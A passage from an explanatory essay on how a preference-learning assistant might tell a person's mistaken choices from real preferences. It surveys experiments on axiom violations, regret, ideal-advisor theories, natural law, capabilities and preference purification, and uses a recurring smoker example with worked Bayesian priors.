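About 85% of subjects accepted a typical axiom, and about 10% accepted a typical rule stating the opposite. Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it when they chose between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed subjects each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices. Subjects could change the choices, give up the axiom, do both, or leave the conflict alone. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave it up. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, though they warn that showing where and when will take much more work.

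The counts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix differ widely between the axioms. The rows in the table below do not add up to 100% because some people changed their choices and still broke the rule.

| Axiom accepted and then broken | Cases | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
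| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Consistency did so well partly because this experiment used an easier version, which only requires a person to give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

Oddly, in about half of the dominance cases, people kept both the dominated gamble and the rule that forbids it. One question offered a 90% chance of $19, with small chances of $3 and $2, against an 85% chance of $19, with small chances of $16 and $2. The first gamble dominates, and it is hard to think of a reason for wanting the second. Gilboa accepts that his test counts people who keep both as rational, which is a serious drawback of letting choosers decide what counts as a mistake. These people may not have followed the explanation, so surviving the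 test doesn't show that a choice had a reason behind it.

### Experiments in which people keep their violations

In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse again tested the effect of showing people arguments, with 147 subjects who were paid according to their choices. Sixty subjects initially violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. The other 87 initially obeyed it, and 33 of them violated it after reading Allais's argument. The number of violators therefore went from 60 to 61. Violations were split about equally between the two directions before the arguments, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Herweg and colleagues take this work as confirming Slovic and Tversky's result.

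Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and changed much of the rest. They tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, left out the opposite and meaningless rules, and called each axiom a "choice assistant". All subjects could revise any of their decisions, including those who had rejected an axiom and those who had obeyed it. They displayed the gambles in a format that showed what each would pay on the same draw, so subjects could see what they might miss.

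Herweg and colleagues call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person then changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up accepting it, and intentional if she went on breaking the axiom and ended up rejecting it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

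They also tried to classify their subjects, but could place fewer than half of them. Of those they placed, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% intentionally rejected at least one. That last group is about 23% of everyone in the experiment.

The definitions also treat inaction unevenly. Someone who declines the choice assistant, breaks the axiom and then clicks through the final stage without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. Someone who accepts the assistant and is equally passive counts as neither intentional nor mistaken. But people may decline an assistant because they like to choose for themselves rather than because they object to transitivity. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tiredness could explain their result, and they point out that in 29% of the intentional cases the person had changed her view of the axiom, so at least those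 people were paying attention. In the other 71%, we can't tell a considered refusal from a lack of interest.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). They confirmed that people prefer the axioms to their opposites. For each axiom, they then tested whether people who broke a rule were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. This was clearly true only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment on the independence axiom had found no difference, with people changing 31% of their choices in either case.

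This comparison matters because some people will change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted. Subjects who accepted an opposite rule and broke it changed their choices to fit it about a fifth of the time. But few people accepted the opposite rules, so some axioms had little data for the comparison. For consistency, Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded only seven violations of the opposite rule. The lack of a difference there is weak evidence that people who changed 79% of their inconsistent answers did not think those answers were mistakes.

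Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original findings, but with smaller effects. In a typical violation, people are choosing between a 20% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $6, and adding a 20% chance of $7 makes the $10 option look better. Once people see this, they can easily agree that the $7 option should have made no difference. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct such violations because they can recognise them, and that people may fail to see violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

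### Why the results differ

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck, among them Benjamin and colleagues, suspected that the implausible rules made the real axioms look attractive by contrast. When Herweg and colleagues left those rules out in Bonn, average acceptance of the axioms fell to 61%. They also changed the wording, the pictures and the selection of axioms, so the missing rules may not fully explain the drop. The suspicion is reasonable, but no one has isolated the effect of the implausible rules.

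The share of axiom violations that appear intentional depends on who is offered a revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered one only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

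Both samples are legitimate. Studying only people who accept a rule shows how they treat their own violations of it, and including everyone else also shows how many people accept the rule. If the chooser sets the standard, a person who never accepted transitivity makes no mistake by violating it, so an investigator who leaves her out will overestimate how often violations are mistakes.

Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people a plain list of prizes and probabilities, which didn't show what the other gamble would have paid on the same draw. If people had made the intentional violations to avoid regret, there should have been fewer of them with this display. But the intentional share was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, close to the earlier figures. So regret is a possible reason for keeping these violations, but the experiment gives little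 evidence that it was people's actual reason.

Dominance was an exception. Nobody chose a dominated gamble when the prizes were listed in order of size, whereas 52% of people had chosen one at least once with the other formats. The ordered list may have removed their reason for choosing it by hiding the possible regret, or it may have made it obvious that the gamble was worse. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the formats differ in both respects.

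### Regret as evidence

A preference learner can use what people say they regret, even though it cannot put everyone through a laboratory experiment. Armstrong has suggested using expressed regret as a normative assumption. If someone says she should not have done something, the learner lowers its estimate of how much she wanted to do it.

In the month when the woman smoked on 27 evenings out of 30, a learner with β at 1 put the odds that she prefers smoking at 26 billion to one. Suppose she voices regret on 20 of the 27 mornings after, and the learner assumes that people voice regret after 80% of the choices that go against their preferences and after 30% of their other choices. The evidence from all 27 mornings then multiplies the odds in favour of abstaining by about 51,000, which still leaves odds of about 500,000 to one that she prefers smoking. If the learner assumes 90% and 10% instead,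 the odds are 96 to one that she prefers abstaining.

To estimate those percentages from data, the learner would need a set of choices already known to go against people's preferences. Expressions of regret are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them, as it does to the smoker's diary.

People also regret outcomes without thinking that they chose badly. Someone who takes gamble A, wins nothing and sees that B would have paid €30 may be miserable and still say that she would choose A again. A learner that treated her misery as evidence of a mistake would steer her towards B, even though A dominates it. Doubts voiced before the outcome are also unreliable evidence, since Bernheim and colleagues found that people's low confidence in a gamble often reflected its risk. A learner therefore needs data on whether she would choose the same way again, given what she knew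 at the time.

A lack of regret is just as hard to interpret. If the smoker never hears of a treatment that would have suited her, she won't regret missing it, though she might have taken back twenty years of smoking had she known about it.

### Better-informed selves

Several philosophers have therefore asked what a person would take back if she knew everything relevant. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly reflects on the relevant facts at the right moments, with no one using praise, pressure or loaded language to move her. A smoker, for example, would picture a hospital ward just as she reached for the packet. If her desire to smoke faded after enough of this, Brandt would call it irrational. He wanted a procedure that uses only facts and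 logic, so that the result would not depend on anyone's values.

In 1986, Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person, in her actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton's version still works when full information would remove a desire. A woman who knew everything about smoking would not want to read a leaflet about it, but she would want her less informed self to read one.

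Benjamin and colleagues cite Railton in support of their experiment. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors in reasoning, and that being closer makes a choice better. They admit that the second assumption could fail. For example, a passenger who spends a week listening to recordings from crashed aircraft learns many facts and may never fly again, but she might have judged better with either less information or a great deal more.

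Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, took the idea furthest in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". He meant this for humanity as a whole, but the process starts from individuals. It can fail to give an answer, as Bernheim and Rangel's ranking does for gum and cigarettes. This can happen if a person's wishes conflict or if equally plausible ways of extrapolating them give different results, and in such cases he wanted the AI to do less.

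### Objections from Sobel and Rosati

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could have the information these theories require. To advise the smoker, her ideal self has to know what it would be like to live each life open to her, and a description is not enough. If she lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. After twenty years as an addict, for example, she could no longer feel a never-smoker's indifference to cigarettes. If she instead lost her memory between lives and recovered all of it at the end, she would have to weigh many unconnected memories at once, and her verdict might depend on her temperament at that moment.

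Sobel also worried that the idealized self might see an ordinary human life the way we see life after a severe brain injury, and might think her actual self would be better off dead. Railton's version reduces this problem because it depends on what she wants for her actual self, not on whether she would trade places, but it doesn't guarantee that her advice will be kind.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions whether the ideal self's wishes have authority over the actual person. What people can appreciate depends on their character, so to feel the appeal of both a cautious life and a reckless one, the ideal self would need traits that no single person can combine. Even if she acquired them, she might be so unlike the smoker that the smoker could reasonably ask why her wishes should count.

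Defenders can reply that most decisions need far less than full information. To decide about tonight's cigarette, the smoker needs to know a good deal about two or three possible futures, but not what it is like to be a nun. People compare a few possible futures all the time, though imperfectly. This makes the theory usable, but someone has to decide how much information is enough and which futures to include.

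In another reply, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson note that Yudkowsky proposed a way of finding out what to do, not a definition of what is good for a person. An AI might therefore consult a parliament of many differently informed versions of the smoker without combining them all in one mind. That would ease Sobel's difficulty about experience, but the result would depend on which versions were included and how many votes each had.

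Rosati suggested that the ideal conditions should be ones the actual person would accept as giving the advice authority. Yudkowsky similarly wants our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The smoker could then reject an adviser who seemed like a stranger to her. But she may trust one sort of adviser at breakfast and another in the evening. Rosati would consult her under ordinary good conditions, when she is thinking calmly and has not been drugged or hypnotised, and this again requires judging which of her states should count.

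### Who chooses the reasons, and when to ask

Even in a laboratory, someone decides which arguments the chooser sees, and that decision can change the result considerably, judging by Humphrey and Kruse's figures. Assuming an argument persuades only people whose choices it opposes, 119 of the 147 participants (81%) would have ended up obeying the sure-thing principle if everyone had read only Savage's argument, compared with 54 (37%) if everyone had read only Allais's. An investigator could report either result as what people want on reflection.

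Showing both arguments would be fairer, but there are always more reasons than anyone can read, and someone must choose the order and wording. Showing people only their own choices has the same problem, because the choices count as conflicting only when they break an axiom the investigator picked. If a person's choices break transitivity, the investigator could equally have shown her how each one spared her a particular regret.

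Nielsen and Rehbeck argue for trusting the revised choice over the original. At the end of their experiment, the subject can see her gambles and the rule together, so she has strictly more information than when she considered them separately. This argument is good when the chooser can see everything relevant at once. It is weaker for the smoker, who at breakfast better understands what smoking does to her lungs but has a poorer sense of how much she will want the cigarette.

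The learner also can't simply go by the smoker's latest judgement, because she may regret last night's cigarette in the morning and then choose to smoke again tonight. Favouring the morning's judgement means assuming that people judge better when they are calm, rested or further from temptation. Many people would accept that assumption, but not in every case. Someone who gives up a promotion while sitting with a dying parent may regret it a year later, even though her judgement could have been better at the bedside.

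So even when the person judges her own choice, we need a prior standard for what counts as a good revision. This standard is fairly modest, since people who disagree about smoking could still agree that she should know the facts, have time to think and be free from pressure. If she meets these conditions and still wants the cigarette, she has made no mistake by this standard. Parfit's man has made no mistake either, if he has considered every fact about next Tuesday's pain and still does not mind it.

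## Judging choices by a stated account of what is worth wanting

Calling Parfit's man wrong about next Tuesday's pain requires a standard for what is worth wanting. Many designers would rather keep such a standard out of a preference learner. The case for including one openly is that it may get in anyway, and other people can argue with a standard that is written down. Designers might, for instance, trust the smoker's calm judgement because they already think she should stop. Sunstein makes a similar point about economics, arguing that analysts who look for errors in people's choices have to take a stand, at least implicitly, on what it means for a life to go well.

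Natural law is the oldest developed standard of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* explains that the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas took it to consist of basic principles of practical reasoning that bind all human beings and that all can know. His *Summa Theologiae* also carefully explains how people come to choose badly.

### Ignorance, passion and malice

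In *The Objects of the Will*, question 8 of that part of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that people always choose something because it appears good to them, even if it isn't, and that nobody wants a bad thing simply because it is bad. A bad choice therefore needs an explanation, which he looks for in the person's reason, feelings or will.

Ignorance is a failure of reason. In question 76 (*Of the Causes of Sin, in Particular*, Thomistic Institute), Aquinas says that two pieces of knowledge keep a man from killing his father: that killing one's father is wrong, and that this man is his father. If he lacks either, he may do it. But if he would have killed the man anyway, his ignorance accompanied the act but did not cause it. An analyst who follows Bernheim's rule could use the same test. If a smoker wrongly thinks filtered cigarettes are harmless but would smoke them just as readily knowing the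 truth, the false belief doesn't explain her choice.

Aquinas's category of ignorance is wider than the one in most error models, because it includes ignorance of the rule as well as of the facts. He also thinks people sometimes choose to be ignorant. Someone who avoids finding out that an act is wrong, so as to do it more freely, acts more voluntarily for that reason. Suppose the smoker throws health leaflets away unread so that she can enjoy her evenings. A rule that discounts all misinformed choices would discount hers, but on Aquinas's view, throwing away the leaflets suggests how much she wants to smoke.

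In question 77, *Of the Cause of Sin, on the Part of the Sensitive Appetite* (Thomistic Institute), Aquinas describes passion as a strong feeling that interferes with judgement. It distracts a person from what she knows and changes how things look to her, much as the state of the tongue changes how food tastes. She still knows the general rule, but she reasons from a different one, that pleasure should be pursued, and so fails to apply her knowledge to the cigarette in front of her. She may even say aloud that she shouldn't smoke it, as a drunk may say wise things that he is in no state to judge.

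This resembles the akrasia in error models. Aquinas adds in question 78, *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, that passion leads a person to choose what she would not otherwise choose. Alice likewise would have reached the café if her route had not passed the doughnuts.

Aquinas uses "malice" to mean knowingly giving up a greater good for a lesser one that the person loves more, rather than to mean cruelty. The person can reason as clearly as a patient who agrees to lose a leg to save his life. In Aquinas's example, a lustful man would rather have his pleasure without offending God, but he takes the pleasure when he can't have both. Malice often comes from a habit that has made the lesser good feel natural. Aquinas compares malice to a chronic disease and passion to one that comes and goes.

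The error models described so far do not count malice as an error. In the notation p(R) = π, ignorance and passion are flaws in the planner p, but malice is in the reward function R. The malicious person's planner gets her what she wants, so a learner that inferred R perfectly would report the lesser good as her preference and find no error. Even Bernheim's "failure of judgement" does not cover malice, because there the person applies an objective that is not her own.

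A smoker's regrets would not reveal malice either. Aquinas thinks people with a bad habit are often sorry afterwards, but mostly because the act brought them some disadvantage, such as a smoker's cough, and not because they dislike the act itself.

Aquinas grants that a malicious person fails to know that the gain she chooses is not worth the loss. Treating malice as a kind of ignorance for this reason assumes that rankings of goods can be true or false, since she may know every fact about the gain and the loss.

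### Two ways to justify the standard

Natural lawyers disagree about how we know which things are good and which goods are greater. Traditional natural lawyers start from human nature. McInerny (1980), in *The Principles of Natural Law*, explains that for Aquinas the good is whatever completes the one who seeks it. People are inclined to preserve themselves, as all creatures are, and to reproduce and raise young, as other animals are, but only people reason. Survival and family belong to the human good when people pursue them consciously and responsibly, so reason has the leading place.

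The philosopher Henry Veatch held that we can observe this natural end and work out what a person must do to reach it. Critics following Hume object that facts about human nature never entail what people ought to do. Veatch answered that an account of human nature already includes what fulfils a human being, and so already includes an "ought". McInerny sees "a certain dated charm" in the worry that it is illicit to move from "Wheaties are good for you" to "You ought to eat Wheaties".

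This answer makes the standard depend on a particular idea of nature. A biologist can show that smoking damages the lungs and that lungs serve to keep people alive. The smoker can agree and still ask why she should care about her lungs' function more than about enjoying her evening. Veatch must also claim that an organism's proper functioning gives it reasons to act, which biologists do not establish.

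Germain Grisez and John Finnis, the leading figures in "new" natural law, do not try to derive what is good from human nature. In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, Grisez (1965) rejected the common view that a person consults human nature to see what is good and evil. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) agree with the critic that sound reasoning cannot put into a conclusion what its premises lack, so no set of purely theoretical truths yields a practical one. They allow that "an honest person would do this" entails "this ought to be done", but only because the premise already contains a moral norm.

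Their method is to keep asking people why they do things. Someone goes to the doctor to get better, and wants to get better for the sake of health. Nobody needs a further reason to want health, so it falls under a basic good. The first of their seven categories of basic goods is life, which includes health and safety, and the second is knowledge. They think people recognize that these goods are worth pursuing by understanding what they are, without inferring it from anything else.

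Finnis calls the goods self-evident because first principles of practical reasoning could not be first if people had to derive them from something else. Grant reports that some critics think he does so mainly because he has conceded Hume's point, but the first explanation is simpler. The drawback of treating the goods as self-evident is that a person who sees nothing worth pursuing in knowledge has made no error in logic, and Grisez and Finnis can't prove her wrong from facts alone.

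The dispute stayed unresolved. In *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, Finnis and Grisez (1981) replied that McInerny had misunderstood them and had judged their reading of Aquinas by his own. Veatch (1981) published *Natural Law and the "Is" - "Ought" Question*, and in *Natural Law and the "Is"-"Ought" Question*, Finnis (1982) invited Veatch to look again at work Finnis had already done.

The two schools can disagree about which choices are mistakes. McInerny objects that Grisez and Finnis deny any objective ranking among the basic goods. A traditional natural law theorist can therefore call it a mistake to prefer a lower good to a higher one, while for Grisez and Finnis putting friendship before health is not in itself a mistake.

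Grisez and colleagues do recognise behaviour that has no reason behind it. Their example is a three-year-old who cleverly raids the cookie jar but is moved only by feeling. If the smoker says she goes out for a cigarette to spend time with her sister, her ultimate reason is fellowship, a basic good. If she says only that she craves one, they would say she is satisfying her senses but not yet fulfilling herself as a whole person. They would also fault an attack on a basic good. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* explains that morality enters when people choose among the goods, not when they recognise them, and that people ought not to impede anyone's flourishing intentionally. This rule is harder to apply to the smoker, who expects the harm to her lungs but doesn't intend it.

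### Objective lists and capabilities

A substantive standard does not need a theory of natural law. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described objective list theories, which hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of good things included knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty.

He also gave an example involving addiction. Suppose someone offers to make you dependent on a drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with a powerful desire for it, and you will always have a supply. If each strong desire a person satisfied made their life go better, the offer would be attractive, but almost everyone would refuse it. The example is evidence against measuring how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires. It doesn't prove that there is an objective list, because people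 might refuse out of a preference about their lives as a whole.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation and play. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. She argued that governments should secure each capability up to a threshold and leave people free to decide whether to use it, so that someone with plenty of food may still fast.

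She did not rely on preferences, partly because people adapt to deprivation. She described malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water, and who had not considered their situation unhealthy or protested about it until they learned more from a government programme. Sunstein similarly says that preferences lose their authority when they are an adaptation to injustice or acute deprivation.

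The list of capabilities gives a different result for the smoker than a list of goods does. If she could stop but prefers not to, she has the capability for health and is not using it, which Nussbaum's view permits. If addiction has left her unable to stop, she has lost a capability on the list, even when she is content. An assistant built on this view might make treatment available to her and, once she was able to use it, buy whatever she asked for.

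Sunstein objects that accounts of welfare based on preferences pay too little attention to what makes a life good for nearly everyone. But he also thinks that objective accounts understate how much people differ in what is good for them. He offers his working presumption as a practical way to meet both objections. The presumption gives way when a life is painful, brutal or short.

### Disagreement, combinations of goods and paternalism

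People who want a substantive standard disagree about its contents. Grisez and colleagues say that their own earlier lists differed somewhat, and Parfit's examples leave out health. A reasonable reply is that a learner needs agreement only about the goods at stake in the choice before it. Veatch and Grisez agreed that health is good but disagreed about why. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a practical principle while disagreeing about its foundations. Such agreement works best for extreme cases. It is much less clear whether dying at 75 instead of 85 makes a life "short" in the relevant sense.

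Even an agreed list leaves open how to combine the goods on it. Suppose three evenings score as follows, on invented scales:

| Evening | Health | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking with her sister | 4 | 7 |
| Staying in without cigarettes | 6 | 4 |
| Sitting with her sister and chewing gum | 6 | 7 |

If only the first two evenings are possible, smoking is better whenever a point of fellowship counts for more than two thirds of a point of health. Smoking then doesn't count as a mistake under a standard that allows a wide range of weights. If the third evening is also possible, smoking is worse than that evening as long as health has any positive weight.

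Natural law theorists can accept that their standard often doesn't settle whether a choice is a mistake. McInerny praises Grisez and Finnis for insisting that people can fulfil themselves in an almost unlimited variety of ways. On this view, a learner should count a choice as a mistake only when no acceptable weighting of the goods makes it best. That makes the standard safer but less useful. Smokers, for example, can usually name something they get from smoking, so whether smoking counts as a mistake depends on whether pleasure or relief is on the list of goods.

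The other objection is paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued that outsiders who overrule a person rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true but misapplied to her. Sunstein also quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about people's self-respect when others manage their choices, even for the better. Defenders can answer that judging a choice mistaken doesn't commit anyone to preventing it. Nussbaum, for example, would protect the opportunity for health and let the person decide whether to use it. This answer is sound for a critic or a friend, but an assistant that shops for someone has to order something, and if it treats her smoking as an error when it fills the basket, its judgement affects what she gets.

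### The standard as a prior over reward functions

A learner can carry a substantive standard in P(R), its prior over reward functions. Someone who thinks health is worth wanting would give more probability to reward functions that rank health highly. If the learner treats the reward function and the planner as independent beforehand, then for observed actions a

P(R, p | a) ∝ P(a | R, p) × P(R) × P(p)

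Even a mild prior of this sort helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. The prior makes it very unlikely that the woman hates her dinner and her friends, so the learner can set aside the anti-greedy planner, even though it fits everything she does. This prior is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because the learner could not have inferred it from her behaviour.

To see how strong a prior on health has to be, suppose that under R₁ abstaining is worth 1 unit more to the woman than smoking, while under R₂ smoking is worth 2.2 units more than abstaining. She is noisily rational, with β = 1. An evening temptation may also add 3.2 units to the pull of a cigarette without making it any better for her. The last column compares how well each combination explains a month in which she smokes on 27 of 30 evenings.

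| Reward function | Temptation | Predicted evenings with smoking | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (health) | No | 27% | 1 in 370 billion |
| R₁ (health) | Yes | 90% | 1 |
| R₂ (smoking) | No | 90% | 1 |
| R₂ (smoking) | Yes | 99.6% | 1 in 720 |

Let h be the prior probability of R₁, and b the prior probability of the temptation. Only the two middle rows matter much, and they fit equally well. The learner will think it more likely than not that her smoking is an error when

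h × b > (1 − h) × (1 − b), which simplifies to h > 1 − b

To call her smoking an error, the learner needs a prior on health above 90% if it gives the temptation a one-in-ten chance, or above 50% if it gives the temptation an even chance. More evenings in the same proportion would not change either threshold. But if the designer left temptation out of the model, the prior odds on health would have to exceed 370 billion to one, because the learner would have to treat 27 evenings as random slips.

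A prior on health can also come from evidence about other people. If the learner set h to 67.7%, the share of smokers in VanFrank and colleagues' survey who wanted to quit, it would classify her smoking as an error once b exceeded 32.3%. This prior describes what smokers say they want, so a new survey could change it. A substantive prior uses the same formula but rests on the claim that health is worth wanting, which no survey of smokers could refute.

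The difference matters when the learner gets better evidence about her. Suppose that at breakfast, when she isn't tempted, she orders cigarettes for the evening ten times out of ten. A woman with R₂ would be far more likely to do this than a woman with R₁. If b is one half, the learner would now keep treating her smoking as a mistake only if the prior odds on health exceeded about 177,000 to one. With any ordinary prior, it would conclude that she prefers to smoke.

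Aquinas would say that her breakfast orders rule out passion and suggest malice, so her choice is still a bad one. A learner could keep that verdict by giving R₂ a probability of zero, but it would then have to treat every breakfast order as a slip or assume a temptation that lasts all day. The resulting model of her would be wrong and would predict her choices poorly.

The designers could instead let the learner infer what she wants as accurately as possible, and keep the standard as a second reward function for the assistant. Suppose the second function makes abstaining worth 5 units more than smoking. If the assistant gives it weight w and gives her own preference weight 1 − w, it will leave cigarettes off the order when 5w is greater than 2.2(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.31. The designers can't infer the right value of w from her behaviour, so they would have to choose it themselves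 and explain to her why the assistant is not buying what it knows she wants.

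## Giving up the search for corrected preferences

An assistant can weigh the smoker's own preference against a standard of health only if the smoker has one. Most error models assume that she does, and that her choices would reveal it if she stopped making errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people have no consistent underlying preference for many everyday choices. If so, economists who "correct" such choices are inventing a preference.

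Some choices have an uncontroversial correction. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often miss the cheapest one, which is a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price alone. There is no similar way to rank an apple and a chocolate bar. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this whether choosing the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake.

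### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists often ask what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues think this question assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences become behaviour. In the notation p(R) = π, R represents the inner agent's preferences, and the shell causes the flaws in p.

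Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent works. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. One candidate for the inner agent is "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists contrast with the fast, automatic "System 1". Infante and colleagues reply that System 1 evolved first and that System 2 seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. They see no reason to expect System 2 to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

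In the main example, Joe is in a cafeteria and chooses whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cream cake or fruit. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If Joe's inconsistency comes from faulty reasoning, SuperReasoner should choose the same dessert wherever it is placed.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He can't infer from these facts how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth, and his own values may not settle it either. If they don't, he has no preference between the two, but he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following that inclination, so he may choose just as Joe does.

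Infante and colleagues argue that a rational person doesn't need a complete ranking to escape the money pump, because someone who never swaps anything is safe from it, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she was first given. And if SuperReasoner did feel obliged to adopt a complete ranking, he would have to fill the gap arbitrarily, so we would learn nothing about Joe from how he filled it.

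The argument works only where a person's values don't determine the choice. If the cake would put Joe in hospital and he cares far more about that than about dessert, SuperReasoner will take the fruit wherever it is placed, and Joe's choice of cake is a mistake by his own values. Infante and colleagues have shown that inconsistency doesn't prove error, but a choice may still be a mistake for other reasons.

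### Two corrections of the same choices

Different methods of correction can also give opposite results. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker designed one for cases such as a doctor who must choose an unconscious patient's treatment using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. It uses prospect theory, in which people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The method estimates these weights, treats any difference between them and the true probabilities as a bias, and recalculates the choice without that bias.

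Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais gambles, over which Savage changed his mind. The drop from certainty to a 99% chance of a fortune feels much bigger than the drop from 11% to 10%. To use invented numbers, suppose w(0.99) = 0.91, w(0.11) = 0.20 and w(0.10) = 0.19, and the person values $500,000 at 1 and $2.5 million at 1.3.

| Option | Value with decision weights | Value with true probabilities |
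|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe: $500,000 for certain | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| First choice, risky: 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000 | 0.967 | 1.02 |
| Second choice, safer: 11% chance of $500,000 | 0.200 | 0.11 |
| Second choice, riskier: 10% chance of $2.5 million | 0.247 | 0.13 |

With the decision weights, this person makes the usual pair of choices, safe first and risky second. After the correction, they choose the risky option both times. Savage revised his own choices the other way, taking the safe option both times. He imagined a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and trusted his preference in that one. Both results are consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which correction is right.

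It is also hard to say where the original error was. People who face these gambles have just read the probabilities, and few would misstate them if asked. The formula fits their choices by treating them as if they held false beliefs, but this may have little to do with how they reasoned.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice that they call regularisation, which means adjusting data to suit a model without claiming to have discovered anything about the people it describes. For example, a model of unemployment may give every jobseeker one home, although some have two and some have none. The doctor could likewise make her patient's answers consistent because her model needs them to be. A shopping assistant that regularised the smoker's orders might record whatever she buys most often as her preference and keep buying cigarettes, and that rule would have been chosen for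 the designers' convenience.

The smoker may be one of the people the critique applies to least. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two systems, one far-sighted and one automatic, is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A woman who resolves every morning to stop fits that description, but someone who has never thought of stopping, and buys cigarettes when they happen to be next to the till, is more like Joe.

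### Coherence without an inner agent

Infante and colleagues took the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied to them in 2016 with a case much like the smoker's. A woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. He argued that we can say she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that a rational agent lives inside her.

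In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) offers a theory to support this reply. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. One of its requirements, which he takes from Broome, is that if she intends an end and believes that some means is both necessary for it and up to her, she also intends the means. Her purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her who meets every such requirement and otherwise differs from her as little as possible. The theory doesn't require this version to exist in her mind.

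Suppose the smoker intends to stay healthy, believes that she must stop smoking to do so, believes that stopping is up to her, and still intends to smoke tonight. Replacing tonight's intention would make her coherent, but so would dropping the intention to stay healthy, and each takes only one change. Beck recognises this problem and breaks the tie with "platitudes about welfare", such as that health is generally good for people. But if a person's attitudes already fit together and she prefers the cake, he thinks her preference outweighs the platitude.

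An assistant built on Beck's account would therefore judge gum better for the smoker who intends to stay healthy, and cigarettes better for one who knows the facts and coherently prefers them. Beck separates that judgement from the question of what to do about it, and suggests that persuasion may be wiser than handing over the better product. His standard is mainly one of consistency, but in the smoker's case two answers are consistent, and he chooses between them using a claim about what is good for people. Oddly, the assistant would also have less to correct in a smoker who feels more helpless. The requirement covers only means that a person thinks are up to her, so a smoker who has lost all hope of stopping does not violate it.

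### Desires that do not add up to a ranking

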